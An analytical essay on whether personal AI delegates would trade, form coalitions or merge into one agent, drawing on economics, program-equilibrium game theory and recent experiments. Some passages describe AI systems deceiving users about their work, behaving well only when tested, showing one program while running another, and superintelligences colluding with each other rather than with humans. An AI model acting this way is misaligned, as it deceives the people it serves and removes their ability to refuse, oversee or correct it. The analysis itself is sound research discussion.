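# Would Personal AI Delegates Merge? Coalitions, Mergers and the Division of Power

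## Personal AI delegates and the ways they could combine

A personal AI delegate is an AI agent whose job is to act for one person and serve that person's interests. "Agent" here means software that can take actions as well as answer questions, such as writing to people, filling in forms, bargaining and spending money. The person it acts for is its *principal*, the word economists and lawyers use for anyone who has someone else act on their behalf. Companies already sell simple delegates, and since 2015 several people who build AI have proposed a society in which everyone has a very capable one.

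The proposal appeals to people who fear that advanced AI will concentrate power. If every person had an equally able and loyal agent, nobody could easily dominate the rest. Some critics doubt that such an order would last. Delegates that serve their principals well will look for deals that make those principals better off, such as alliances, pooled bargaining or, in the extreme case, merging into a single agent with a compromise goal. Even if everyone agreed to every step, the world might end up with only one or a few powers.

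### Who has proposed a delegate for everyone

The idea goes back to OpenAI's beginnings. In June 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a laboratory that would build general AI before anyone else did and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it seemed the safest. He also suggested that a board of five should decide what "the good of the world" required in unclear cases, so his distributed plan included a small central authority from the start. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, along with other correspondence released through the two men's court case and OpenAI's own posts. That December they drafted the public announcement. Musk's version described AI as "an extension of all individual human wills" and looked towards a future "desired by the sum of humanity". Altman's revision,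 an hour later, kept the reference to individual wills but removed the one to the sum of humanity. Much of the later dispute is over whether agents built to serve separate individuals would end up serving a combined will anyway. Some critics say that if they would, developers might as well build AI to serve the combined will from the outset.

Greg Brockman, another founder, made the safety argument to Musk in March 2016, in a draft reply to a magazine's fact checker. He wrote that if there were many agents of about the same ability, "they could keep any one bad actor in check", but added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. The argument depends on the agents remaining separate as well as roughly equal, because they can't keep a bad actor in check if most of them have joined it.

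Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter that Mark Zuckerberg signed in July 2025, sets out the aim to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone", so that people can direct it towards what they value in their own lives. Zuckerberg writes that others in the industry instead want to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole. The letter describes what such a system would do for its user but doesn't discuss how billions of them would deal with one another.

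The most worked-out version of this idea, Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, also dates from 2025. It describes a "personal advocate" for each person and calls it a "fiduciary extension of yourself". A fiduciary is someone, like a trustee, who must put another's interests before their own. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay starts from a problem in economics: people's actions can harm others who had no say, as when diesel fumes drift into a house. The economist Ronald Coase argued that the parties could settle such conflicts by private payment if bargaining were cheap. But the costs of finding the other parties, haggling and enforcing the result, which economists call *transaction costs*, tend to outweigh the gain, so governments step in with blanket rules. Krier thinks an agent might do for pennies what costs $10,000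 in legal fees today.

In one of the essay's examples, a delegate for the parent of a child with asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery firm's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour and takes the cheaper option. When a neighbour in labour needs the road, everyone's agents drop the price and clear the way.

Krier gives government several roles. Bargaining can't settle who holds the initial rights, such as whether residents have a right to quiet or drivers have a right to make noise, and Krier treats this as a constitutional choice because it decides who ends up richer. Courts would enforce the agents' contracts, public vouchers could give poor people decent agents, and the state would forbid anything that risks a catastrophe. Each agent would follow the law first, then its provider's rules, and serve its user within those limits. The thought experiment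 in which each agent answers to one person alone therefore assumes a stricter loyalty than Krier proposes. Krier expects competition to keep providers honest, because switching will be almost effortless and users will quickly detect and drop an agent that works against them.

Krier also concedes that whoever holds political power can promise not to exploit it and then break the promise, because nobody above them can enforce it. This problem bears on any very large combination of agents. The essay proposes public records of agents' deals and automated auditing as countermeasures, which would increase the consequences of breaking a promise without making it impossible.

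Obadia (2026) describes a similar world in a later programme thesis for ARIA, a British research agency. The thesis describes AI agents as "faithful representatives" that hold their users' private information and pursue their own objectives, and contrasts this world of many agents with one that has a single all-powerful AI.

### What delegates do in late 2026

Products now on sale already do some of the simpler tasks of a personal delegate. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented the company's personal agent on 8 September. It reads email, books travel, negotiates and pays with the user's card, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). By Meta's count, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created one in the first month and a half. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) follows one user, a retired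 man in Houston. His agent noticed that some shirts he had bought were now on sale and, when the shop refused to match the price, suggested wording that got him $54.11 back. It also telephoned companies to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, which saved about $500 a year. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) extended the company's equivalent, called dots, to ordinary paying subscribers worldwide. Altman has told reporters to expect a version for billions of people someday, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

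In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. They also raise what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which an agent with its own motives may withhold information or act against what the principal intended. They think most present agents have no hidden agenda, though agents can still go wrong. One Muse user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer without permission. OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done.

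These delegates are closely supervised and mostly deal with shops. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers better evidence on delegates that deal with each other at some length. In December 2025, the company's Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell, what they wanted and what they would pay. The models then traded for them in an office marketplace for a week without asking anyone for approval. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. In two of four parallel runs, each person had an even chance of getting Anthropic's smallest model instead of its strongest. For the same item, the strongest model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals equally fair whichever model had represented them.

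This is a problem for Krier's reliance on competition, because users won't abandon an agent whose failings they don't notice. The sample was small, though, and came from one company's staff. Of the 28 people who had each model once in those two runs, 17 ranked the stronger model's results higher, so perhaps the gap was partly visible to users.

### A driveway and some terms

The argument about combination uses a few terms from economics and decision theory, which can be explained with a parking example. Ana has a driveway that is empty on weekdays, and Ben works across the road. On any morning, Ben has a 60% chance of finding a free space on the street, and otherwise pays £20 at a garage. Each has a delegate acting for them, which makes Ana and Ben the principals.

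A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a score, with higher scores for outcomes that are better for the person concerned. If we measure scores in pounds for simplicity, Ben's delegate scores a free space at 0 and the garage at −20. The *expected value* of a gamble is the average of its scores, each multiplied by its probability, so looking for a space on the street has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−20) = −8. If Ana's driveway costs £6, its score is −6, and Ben's delegate prefers it. Ana dislikes having a stranger's car outside the window as much as losing £3 a day, so she gains £3 overall. Any price between £3 and £8 leaves both of them better off.

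A change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off is a *Pareto improvement*. This deal is one if we count only Ana and Ben, but not if we also count the garage owner, who loses £8 a day in expected custom. Similarly, when any alliance of delegates benefits all its members, their gains may come partly from other people's losses.

The last term, *singleton*, applies on a larger scale. In the literature, it means a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. That decision-maker could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a machine, and it could be good or bad. The street would have a tiny version of a singleton if one body made every parking decision and nobody could overrule it.

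### From a single trade to a single agent

Ana's and Ben's delegates could combine to very different depths, and people who argue about "merging" often have different depths in mind.

The shallowest combination is a *single trade*, such as one day in the driveway for £6. The principal can control nearly everything in it. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes planned spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) reports that users of OpenAI's shopping feature check the items and the total, then approve the purchase with a face scan or fingerprint. Tomašev and colleagues class a financial trade, unlike drafting an email, as an action that nobody can simply undo. However, refunds and card disputes repair many mistakes, and the worst case is usually one bad purchase.

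With a *standing contract*, such as renting out her driveway every weekday for a year, Ana gives up some future choices for a steady income. She still controls whatever the terms don't mention, and she can leave when the year ends, or earlier if she pays what the contract requires. Krier imagines a health insurer that offers a lower premium if the customer lets their own delegate discourage them from buying sugary food. The customer has agreed to this and may well be glad of it, but a deal with an outside company now shapes how the delegate treats its own principal.

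In a *coalition*, or bloc, delegates coordinate their actions but keep separate goals and principals. Forty commuters' delegates might go to the garage together and ask for a group rate. Ben can tell his delegate to leave at any time, and he loses only the group's leverage. Krier expects "flash coalitions" that form over one issue and then dissolve, for example among residents facing a polluting factory. A coalition that lasts for years is harder to leave, even when the rules for leaving stay the same, because members arrange their affairs around it.

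The forty could go further and appoint a *shared representative*, one agent that speaks for all of them. Krier's design for this is a "bargaining club" of homeowners facing a developer who wants to build. Each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal goes through, everyone gets a common price, so an owner who exaggerates their minimum gains nothing and may prevent the deal. The owners keep their property and keep their minimums private, but each gives up the power to direct the talks alone. They can dismiss the representative, provided the club's rules allow it and they still have their own delegates to take over.

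A *jointly built successor* is a new agent that the delegates design together and give their resources to, including the parking budgets, the contracts and the authority to sign. Krier's essay does not go this far. After the handover, a principal controls only what the founding terms grant, which might be a lot (such as a veto or the right to withdraw their share) or very little. Ben's old delegate may still exist, but it has nothing left to bargain with. The members can reverse the arrangement only if the successor cooperates or they have kept enough resources to force it to.

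The deepest combination is a merger into *one agent with one goal*. The delegates' goals combine, for instance into a sum of Ana's score and Ben's. An agent that maximises this sum with equal weights will park Ben's car in Ana's driveway every day, since that costs Ana £3 and saves Ben £8. It has no reason to care whether Ben pays her, because a payment takes from one score exactly what it adds to the other. Ana might still have been wise to join, if the merged agent's other decisions favour her often enough. But she can no longer refuse, and no agent is left to take her side. The merged agent will release her only if a split scores well on the combined goal, or if the original terms bind it to do so. Such a merger needs no new machine. If forty delegates on forty computers all rewrote their goals to the same compromise, they would be one agent in the sense that matters here, even though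 the forty people they served still thought they each had their own delegate.

Delegates need not pass through these forms in order, and a group could stay in a coalition indefinitely. They could also combine closely on one matter and only loosely on others, for example by creating a successor that manages only the parking.

### Concentration without any agreement

Power over many agents could also gather in one place without the delegates agreeing to anything.

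One owner might acquire many agents, or much better ones. Project Deal hints at how this advantage could compound, because stronger agents get better terms, and better terms pay for more and stronger agents. This extrapolates from a week of trading in items such as snowboards and ping-pong balls, and Anthropic raises compounding inequality only as a question. If this did happen, the people who lost influence would not have their interests included in a compromise goal, unlike in a merger.

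The other possibility is that one company supplies everybody's delegate. Constantin reports that each Muse agent runs on its own isolated virtual machine and cannot reach the others. That is a real obstacle to the agents forming a bloc inside Meta's service, but it does not limit Meta, which supplies the model and the gatekeeping software that decides when to stop and ask the user. Meta has also announced a confidential version in which it cannot observe the workspace, but it would still shape how the agents behave. According to Newsroom America, Zuckerberg has said that Meta will fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, so the company earns more when users buy more. Ten million delegates could therefore all lean slightly towards buying without communicating with one another.

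## The argument that AI agents gain by merging

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, made the case for expecting mergers long before any of these products existed, in a short message to a mailing list about advanced AI (Dai 2008, *trade or merge?*). Dai started with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they face transaction costs and miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on more *agency costs*, the losses that arise because managers and employees have their own interests.

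Dai thought that AI agents might find merging much more attractive. Two of them could build a joint successor that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. The new agent would have no interests besides the agreed ones, so nobody would have to keep watching it. The two agents would only have to check its goal once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs. Dai wrote that if this is right, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton.

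Minds that can't merge in this way might instead all rewrite their goals to the same compromise, with a trusted third party confirming that each had done so. Dai noticed that this process might stop once only two blocs remain, because no third party would be left to check them.

Dai came back to the subject in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. The claim was now broader: AIs will probably coordinate more cheaply than people and on a larger scale, and merging is one example of how they might do it. Put together, the two posts give roughly this argument:

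1. Agents with different goals lose value to conflict, to bargaining and to enforcing their agreements.
2. Agents with a common goal avoid these losses.
3. AI agents can adopt a common goal, and can verify that the others have adopted it, for less than the losses would have cost them.
4. They can choose the common goal so that each expects it to serve its original goal better than staying separate would.
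5. Capable agents take such opportunities, or lose out to agents that do.

Therefore AI agents will merge, and go on merging until one is left or no further merger pays.

The fifth premise doesn't require every AI to be keen on merging. Dai defended it by pointing out that AI designers can try far more kinds of mind than biological evolution did. Some of those minds will be much better at coordinating than humans, and competition should favour them. One critic objected that evolution often rewards cheats, who collect the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that this kind of cooperation comes with some mechanism to make it mutual. The argument therefore depends heavily on verification, which is its hardest part technically.

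### The values handshake

The blogger Scott Alexander told the best-known version of the story in an April Fool's Day post in 2018. Humans build an AI that aims to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that aims to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two AIs met and went to war, either could lose everything, and both would have to spend resources on weapons. The winner might end up too weak to resist another attacker, and the loser might do something drastic as it was being defeated. If both can predict who would win, they don't need a war to find out.

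An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks could sign a treaty and divide the universe. Alexander thought they would do better with what people now call a *values handshake*, in which both AIs rewrite themselves as a single new agent. Its goal mixes paperclips and thumbtacks in proportion to the original agents' chances of winning a conflict, such as 60 to 40. Some resources might be better for making paperclips and others for thumbtacks, and the merged agent could put each to its best use without any trading. It would also present a united front to any third party.

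Issawiki's entry on Alexander's post *The Hour I First Believed* points out that two superintelligences could shake hands only with each other. Alexander's reasoning doesn't rule this out, and the result could be several blocs instead of a singleton.

### Fight, split or merge

Some arithmetic shows where the gains from merging come from, and that they're narrower than the story suggests. Suppose agents A and B contest 100 units of some resource. A fight would destroy 20 units and leave the winner with the other 80, and A would win with 60% probability. For now, each agent cares only about its own units and values every unit equally.

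If they fight, A can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units and B can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. If they split the resource in proportion to their chances, A gets 60 and B gets 40. Both do better, and their gains of 12 and 8 add up to the 20 units the fight would have destroyed. Any split that gives A between 48 and 68 units leaves both at least as well off as fighting.

If they merge, the new agent controls the same 100 units. It can spend 60 on A's goal and 40 on B's, which achieves exactly what the split did. It can't improve on this for both of them, because every extra unit for one goal comes out of the other. Even matching the split requires the right objective, since an agent that maximised a sum in which A's units counted 0.6 and B's counted 0.4 would spend all 100 on A's goal. Merging and an ordinary division of property are both better than fighting here.

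Merging beats splitting in this example only if we add something else, such as *joint production*. The pool might yield 110 units if somebody manages it as a whole, but only 100 if the agents divide it. The merged agent can then provide 66 and 44 units. Alexander's united front is a gain of this kind, since two agents may defend themselves better together than apart.

Agents may also gain by merging when they have a *shared concern*. Suppose that A and B both care about clean air as well as their own projects, and that each unit spent on clean air is worth 0.7 to each of them. After a split, neither spends anything on clean air, because a unit spent on its own project is worth 1 to it. But a merged agent that counts both equally values each unit spent on clean air at 1.4, so it spends all 100 there, and A and B each get 70.

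The remaining possibility is *costly enforcement*. If each agent must spend a tenth of its share on guarding the rest, the split leaves them with 54 and 36. A merged agent has no internal rival to guard against, so it keeps the full 60 and 40.

| Situation | Split (A, B) | Merge (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain division of 100 units | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| Joint production yields 110 | 60, 40 | 66, 44 |
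| Shared concern for clean air | 60, 40 | 70, 70 |
| Guarding costs a tenth | 54, 36 | 60, 40 |

Guarding can also make the peace less secure. The political scientist James Fearon modelled this for rival states in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). Arming to deter an attack makes the status quo less valuable, so war becomes relatively more attractive, which in turn increases the need for arms. In the example, if guarding took a fifth of each share instead of a tenth, the split would leave A and B with 48 and 32, the same as they could expect from fighting.

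Enforcement also matters in the other two cases, because a contract could in principle capture the same gains. A and B could each promise to spend everything on clean air. But if B keeps its promise and A spends its own 60 units on itself, A gets 60 from its own spending and 28 from B's 40 units. That total of 88 is more than the 70 A would get if both kept their promises. B would also gain by breaking its promise if A kept its own. If a court could hold both to their promises cheaply, they would not need to merge.

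Dai, too, thinks enforcement is usually a bigger obstacle than bargaining, and illustrates the point with two countries that agree to roll dice instead of going to war. In the example, a draw that gives A everything with 60% probability would save the 20 units. But if A lost the draw, it could still attack and win with 60% probability, so B's chance of losing everything would rise from 60% to 84%. B would be foolish to agree unless something bound A to the result.

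So the case for merging holds only if merging takes fewer resources than the contracts, courts and guards it would replace.

### Does a common goal remove the losses?

The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued with Dai about this for years, doubts that shared values would improve coordination as much as the argument requires. He argues that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Two ambulance crews with the same goal may both drive to one accident while another goes unattended. A common goal takes away their reasons to lie and cheat, but they still have to gather information, share it and divide the work. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson called it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system.

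Dai replied that most real-world coordination costs come from differences in values. In large companies, for instance, people shirk, managers spend money on watching them, and departments fight over budgets. I don't think this fully answers Hanson, but the argument requires only that the savings from honesty exceed the cost of merging, not that a common goal remove every cost. Those savings could be large in organisations full of people with their own agendas.

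Another objection is that a compromise goal may only be efficient trade under a different description. Economists call an outcome efficient when it leaves no Pareto improvement to make. If the parties can also mix any two possible outcomes, for example by drawing lots, then every efficient outcome maximises a weighted sum:

*w* × (A's score) + (1 − *w*) × (B's score), for some weight *w* between 0 and 1.

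If Krier's delegates bargained perfectly, an observer could describe them as one agent with a compromise goal, even though none of them had merged. For example, Ben's car would end up in Ana's driveway whether he rented the space or a merged agent assigned it to him.

The objection is correct about outcomes in cases like the first row of the table, where splitting and merging tie. But it doesn't account for who holds power afterwards, since Ana keeps her right to refuse only if the delegates stay separate. The objection also exposes a tension between Krier's forecast and Dai's, because the easier delegates make ordinary bargaining and enforcement, the less they can save by merging.

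### Agents without a utility function

Dai's 2008 message assumed that agents have utility functions that somebody could write down and average. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and developers train them without writing any such function. Critics of the 2019 post objected that even if an advanced AI behaved as though it were maximising something, its network might encode the goal in a form that nobody could extract.

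Dai answered that combining utility functions was only an example, and that agents could also negotiate over a successor and build it without a utility function. They would not need to write their goals out as formulas either, because they could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values, then train a new agent to maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some AIs had values too tangled to separate, Dai expected others with separable values to be nearly as intelligent and to outcompete them by merging. Dai has also argued that self-improving AIs will probably end up with an explicit, stable representation of their values, since this protects against drift and manipulation.

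Recent experiments test whether current models have preferences coherent enough to average. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from the least to the most desirable, and had models choose between these and 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of the comparisons without reasoning and 59% with it, while a smaller version of the model reached 74% with reasoning. The test is strict, since a model fails a comparison if it chooses a better version even slightly less often than a worse one. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Still, the results count against an earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues that coherent values emerge as models get larger.

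*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) concludes from the wider evidence, more favourably to Dai, that coherence does improve with scale and with explicit training. It also predicts that systems of many agents will add to the pressure towards coherence, because agents must be predictable enough for others to plan around them.

Some evidence also suggests that researchers can locate a model's preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, recorded which tasks two open models chose and found a pattern of internal activity in each that predicted the choices. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, pushing this activity in favour of one task and against the other made the model choose the favoured task about 99% of the time, and reversing the push reduced this to about 1%.

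That looks encouraging for Dai's proposal only as long as the model keeps the same persona. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil persona, the same pattern ranked harmful tasks above harmless ones, reversing its usual order. They found no clear sign of one fixed set of preferences underlying all the personas. Two agents that wanted to average their values would first have to decide which persona's values to use.

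*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of neurons that carry information about reward. But these neurons seem to track how well the model is likely to do at a task, rather than how it would use 100 units of resources.

Personal delegates may be easier to merge than AI models in general. Much of what a delegate pursues comes from its principal, and some of that will be in ordinary records such as budgets, instructions and minimum prices. Delegates could combine those records without extracting anything from a neural network. They would still need a way to know that each agent acts on its record.

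### Would the concentration be gradual?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, accepts that AIs will one day coordinate well but disputes what follows from that. Barnett thinks their ability to coordinate will improve gradually, so power would also concentrate gradually. People could see this happening, notice the harm before it became extreme, and pull back if the downsides grew too large. Barnett also expects humans to hand control to AIs while the AIs coordinate only modestly better than people do. Our smarter descendants would then have to deal with the problem of a flawlessly united group of AIs.

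One reply was that developers already merge AI models by combining their numerical weights. Barnett answered that the relevant kind of merging is two agents becoming one that pursues both their values, and doubted that combining weights reliably achieves this. The technical results since then are mixed. *Merge and Guide* (2025) studied value models, which are networks that score text for qualities such as harmlessness or humour. Merging several into one gave results close to a weighted combination of their separate scores, which is like the averaging that Dai described. However, researchers had built those models only to score text.

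Whole language models are harder to combine. According to *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), merging models that specialise in different objectives often produces sharp trade-offs between those objectives, because separate training makes the models' weights incompatible. The paper's remedy was to train each specialist from the start on a mixture of data that kept it compatible with the others. Delegates from rival companies wouldn't be trained this way by default, so for now the evidence favours Barnett's view that AIs can't simply merge.

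Once agents could merge, the change might still be abrupt. In the guarding example, a merger saves 10 units. If setting it up takes 15 units, A and B stay apart, and they still do at 11. At 9 they merge. A steady improvement in technology could therefore produce a long period with no mergers, followed by many at once. How abrupt this would be depends on how much the gains and setup requirements vary between pairs of agents. With wide variation, some pairs would merge years before others, and people would get the warning that Barnett expects.

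A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. Another of Barnett's critics pointed to climate change and ransomware, where the harm has been obvious for years and effective action has been slow or absent. Mergers of delegates might be even harder to stop, because the people best placed to object would be getting better deals through their own merged agents. Barnett's plan to leave the final stage to smarter successors postpones the merger without giving a reason why it wouldn't happen, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants power to stay divided.

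### Why merged agents might not need laws

In a 2019 post, Dai disputed Hanson's *Prefer Law To Values* and reached a conclusion about law that matters to anyone outside the merger. Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mostly that the locals obey the law and respect property. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans, people could live long and comfortably on their savings, because the robots would have their own reason to maintain that law.

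Merging removes that reason, because agents that share one goal have no property disputes with each other for courts to settle. Laws protecting humans would then survive only if the merged agent's goal favoured them or if humans could enforce them themselves. Dai concluded that trying to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile if AIs can coordinate in this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, describes a similar outcome without a full merger. In a passage that appears in a discussion of *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals and predicts that they would cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people can't reason reliably about the code of such systems. European colonial powers are a rough historical parallel. They fought each other repeatedly but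 still divided much of Africa among themselves, and the rules they kept with one another did little for the people who lived there.

Dai's inference has to change for personal delegates. Dai was writing about AIs in general, whose goals might have nothing to do with human welfare, while each loyal delegate brings a person's interests into the merged goal. People represented this way might not need the law much. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues against Hanson that an AI that wanted you to have what you value would be far better, in principle, than one with different values that traded with you. But the merged goal protects people only as far as it includes their interests. Someone with no delegate, or with one too weak to bargain for much influence, would depend on legal rights that the merged agent no longer needed for its own purposes.

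The inference also weakens if merging stops short of a singleton. Two or more blocs would still need rules for dealing with each other, as Dai's own point about the missing referee implies. It is less clear whether those rules would include courts that ordinary people could use, because a treaty between blocs can keep the peace without giving anyone inside them a right to sue.

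## How agents could verify and bind one another

Dai's argument holds only if agents can check each other's promises or goals using fewer resources than they would lose in a conflict. Game theorists have studied one way to do this since the 1980s, in which each agent reads the other's program before either acts.

Their usual test case is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two agents each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get language models to cooperate, uses a version in which each agent in effect starts with one point. An agent that cooperates gives up that point, and the other agent gains two. The table lists A's points first.

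| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by defecting, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. The clean-air promises in the earlier example have the same structure. When Tewolde and colleagues told recent language models to maximise their own points in one-off games like this, the models almost always defected.

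As in that example, a bare promise to cooperate doesn't help. But if A's program can read B's, B's choice of program affects what A does, and B may lose more from A's response than it gains by defecting.

### Recognising a copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) worked out the simplest case. Each player submits a program, and a computer runs both, giving each the other's text as input. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both players cooperate and get 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*.

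This arrangement is fragile because one extra space in one program's text makes both defect. Delegates from rival companies would fail to cooperate even if they behaved identically in every situation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

### Cooperation by proof

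Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its logic proves only true statements.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this. It applies when a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true". In that case, the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument then goes as follows:

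1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose that it has a proof.
2. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate.
3. The system can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement. Both FairBots find the proof, and they cooperate.

Nothing here requires the two texts to match, so FairBots in different programming languages can cooperate.

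FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could get 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot defects against them and gets the extra point. Before cooperating, it also looks for a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

Giving others the benefit of the doubt can also leave a program worse off. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled an open question about a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Against a program that works like FairBot, it cooperates while the other defects.

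Programs can also run each other instead of searching for proofs. If each program always ran the other, they would never finish, but they can avoid this by occasionally, at random, cooperating without running the other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* finds such programs relatively robust, partly because they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same.

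### Stable deals can be unfair

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, of a kind game theorists call a *folk theorem*. A player's *threat point* is the lowest score that the other players can together hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because a player can always defect. Tennenholtz showed that some set of programs makes any outcome stable if the players can produce it and it gives each of them at least their threat point.

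Many of these outcomes are lopsided. Suppose the programs make B cooperate every time and A cooperate with 55% probability, but make both defect if either player submits a different program. A gets 2.45 points on average and B gets 1.10. B has no reason to switch, since any other program would leave it with at most 1. Mutual defection is also stable.

Reading each other's programs can help delegates keep a deal, but it doesn't ensure that the deal is fair, and the stronger side may be able to insist on the one it prefers. The theorem also considers only one player switching programs at a time. A group of delegates might do better by switching together, and Tennenholtz's programs don't guard against that.

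### Language models as readers

Before language models, reading an opponent's code had little practical use. In a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly, as Glass (2026) notes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*.

Language models are much better at predicting what a program will do from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better. An error rate of one in eight might be acceptable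 for a small purchase, but not for an irreversible merger.

The researchers then had agents write programs that could read their opponent's code, over ten rounds of rewriting. The agents told to deceive didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The programs relied on the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the agents mostly adapted to what they had seen of their opponents, which suggests that a track record can partly replace inspection. Delegates considering a one-off merger wouldn't have a record of similar mergers to go on.

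Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. Nine strategies took turns holding 60 units. Each time, a language model read the holder's strategy and another strategy, then decided whether the holder would split the units with the other or keep them all. The highest-scoring strategy shared only with those that would share with it. The one that always kept everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last.

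However, the language model applied each strategy as written, so no player could publish a generous strategy and follow a selfish one.

### The code on show and the code that runs

A real delegate could send a counterpart a cooperative program and then run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both agents can change what they will do without changing what the other sees, reading programs adds no stable outcomes to those of the ordinary game (leaving aside agents that choose their programs at random). In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents then defect.

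One agent can't fully verify another by testing it, because the other could behave well only in tests if it can tell them from the real thing. Secure chips can sign a statement of which program they are running, but then the agents have to trust the chips' maker.

Programs can cooperate even with partial information about each other. The same researchers simulated populations of eight simple programs that received imperfect clues about which program they faced, and rated how informative the clues were from 0 to 1. When the programs required 80% confidence that the other program was worth cooperating with, mutual defection was the only stable result at 0.47, but every simulated population ended up cooperating fully at 0.48. Barnett doesn't expect this kind of sudden change, although less cautious programs crossed their threshold at much lower values.

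Even genuine code may reveal little about a modern AI system, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. According to Duclaux and colleagues, as of November 2026 researchers still have much to do before they can apply this theory to large neural networks. Their computer-checked proofs run to about 159,000 lines but cover only toy programs, many just a few lines long. Language models wrote most of those lines in about two months, so writing proofs may soon matter less than knowing what to prove about a network. An inspector would look for something like the preference pattern that Gilg and colleagues found inside Gemma, but that pattern reversed when the model changed persona.

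### Building a successor together

Dai proposes that the two agents avoid these problems by building a successor together. An existing agent has a history that its counterpart didn't see, and it may be hiding another program or some of its resources. With a new agent, A and B can agree on the design, watch every step of its construction and switch it on somewhere that neither controls alone. This lets them verify the successor without having to verify each other.

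This makes code much harder to fake, but it doesn't make neural networks easier to interpret. OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra itself and still got a model that deceived users. Two agents that trained a successor would face the same difficulty, and each would also have to worry that the other had tampered with the training data. A weaker delegate might be unable to spot a flaw in a stronger one's design, so in a merger of forty delegates, many would have to rely on others' checks.

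The agents would also have to hand over their resources. If A goes first, B can keep its own resources and attack. They could reduce this risk by transferring small amounts in turn, but this wouldn't reveal anything that either had hidden from the start.

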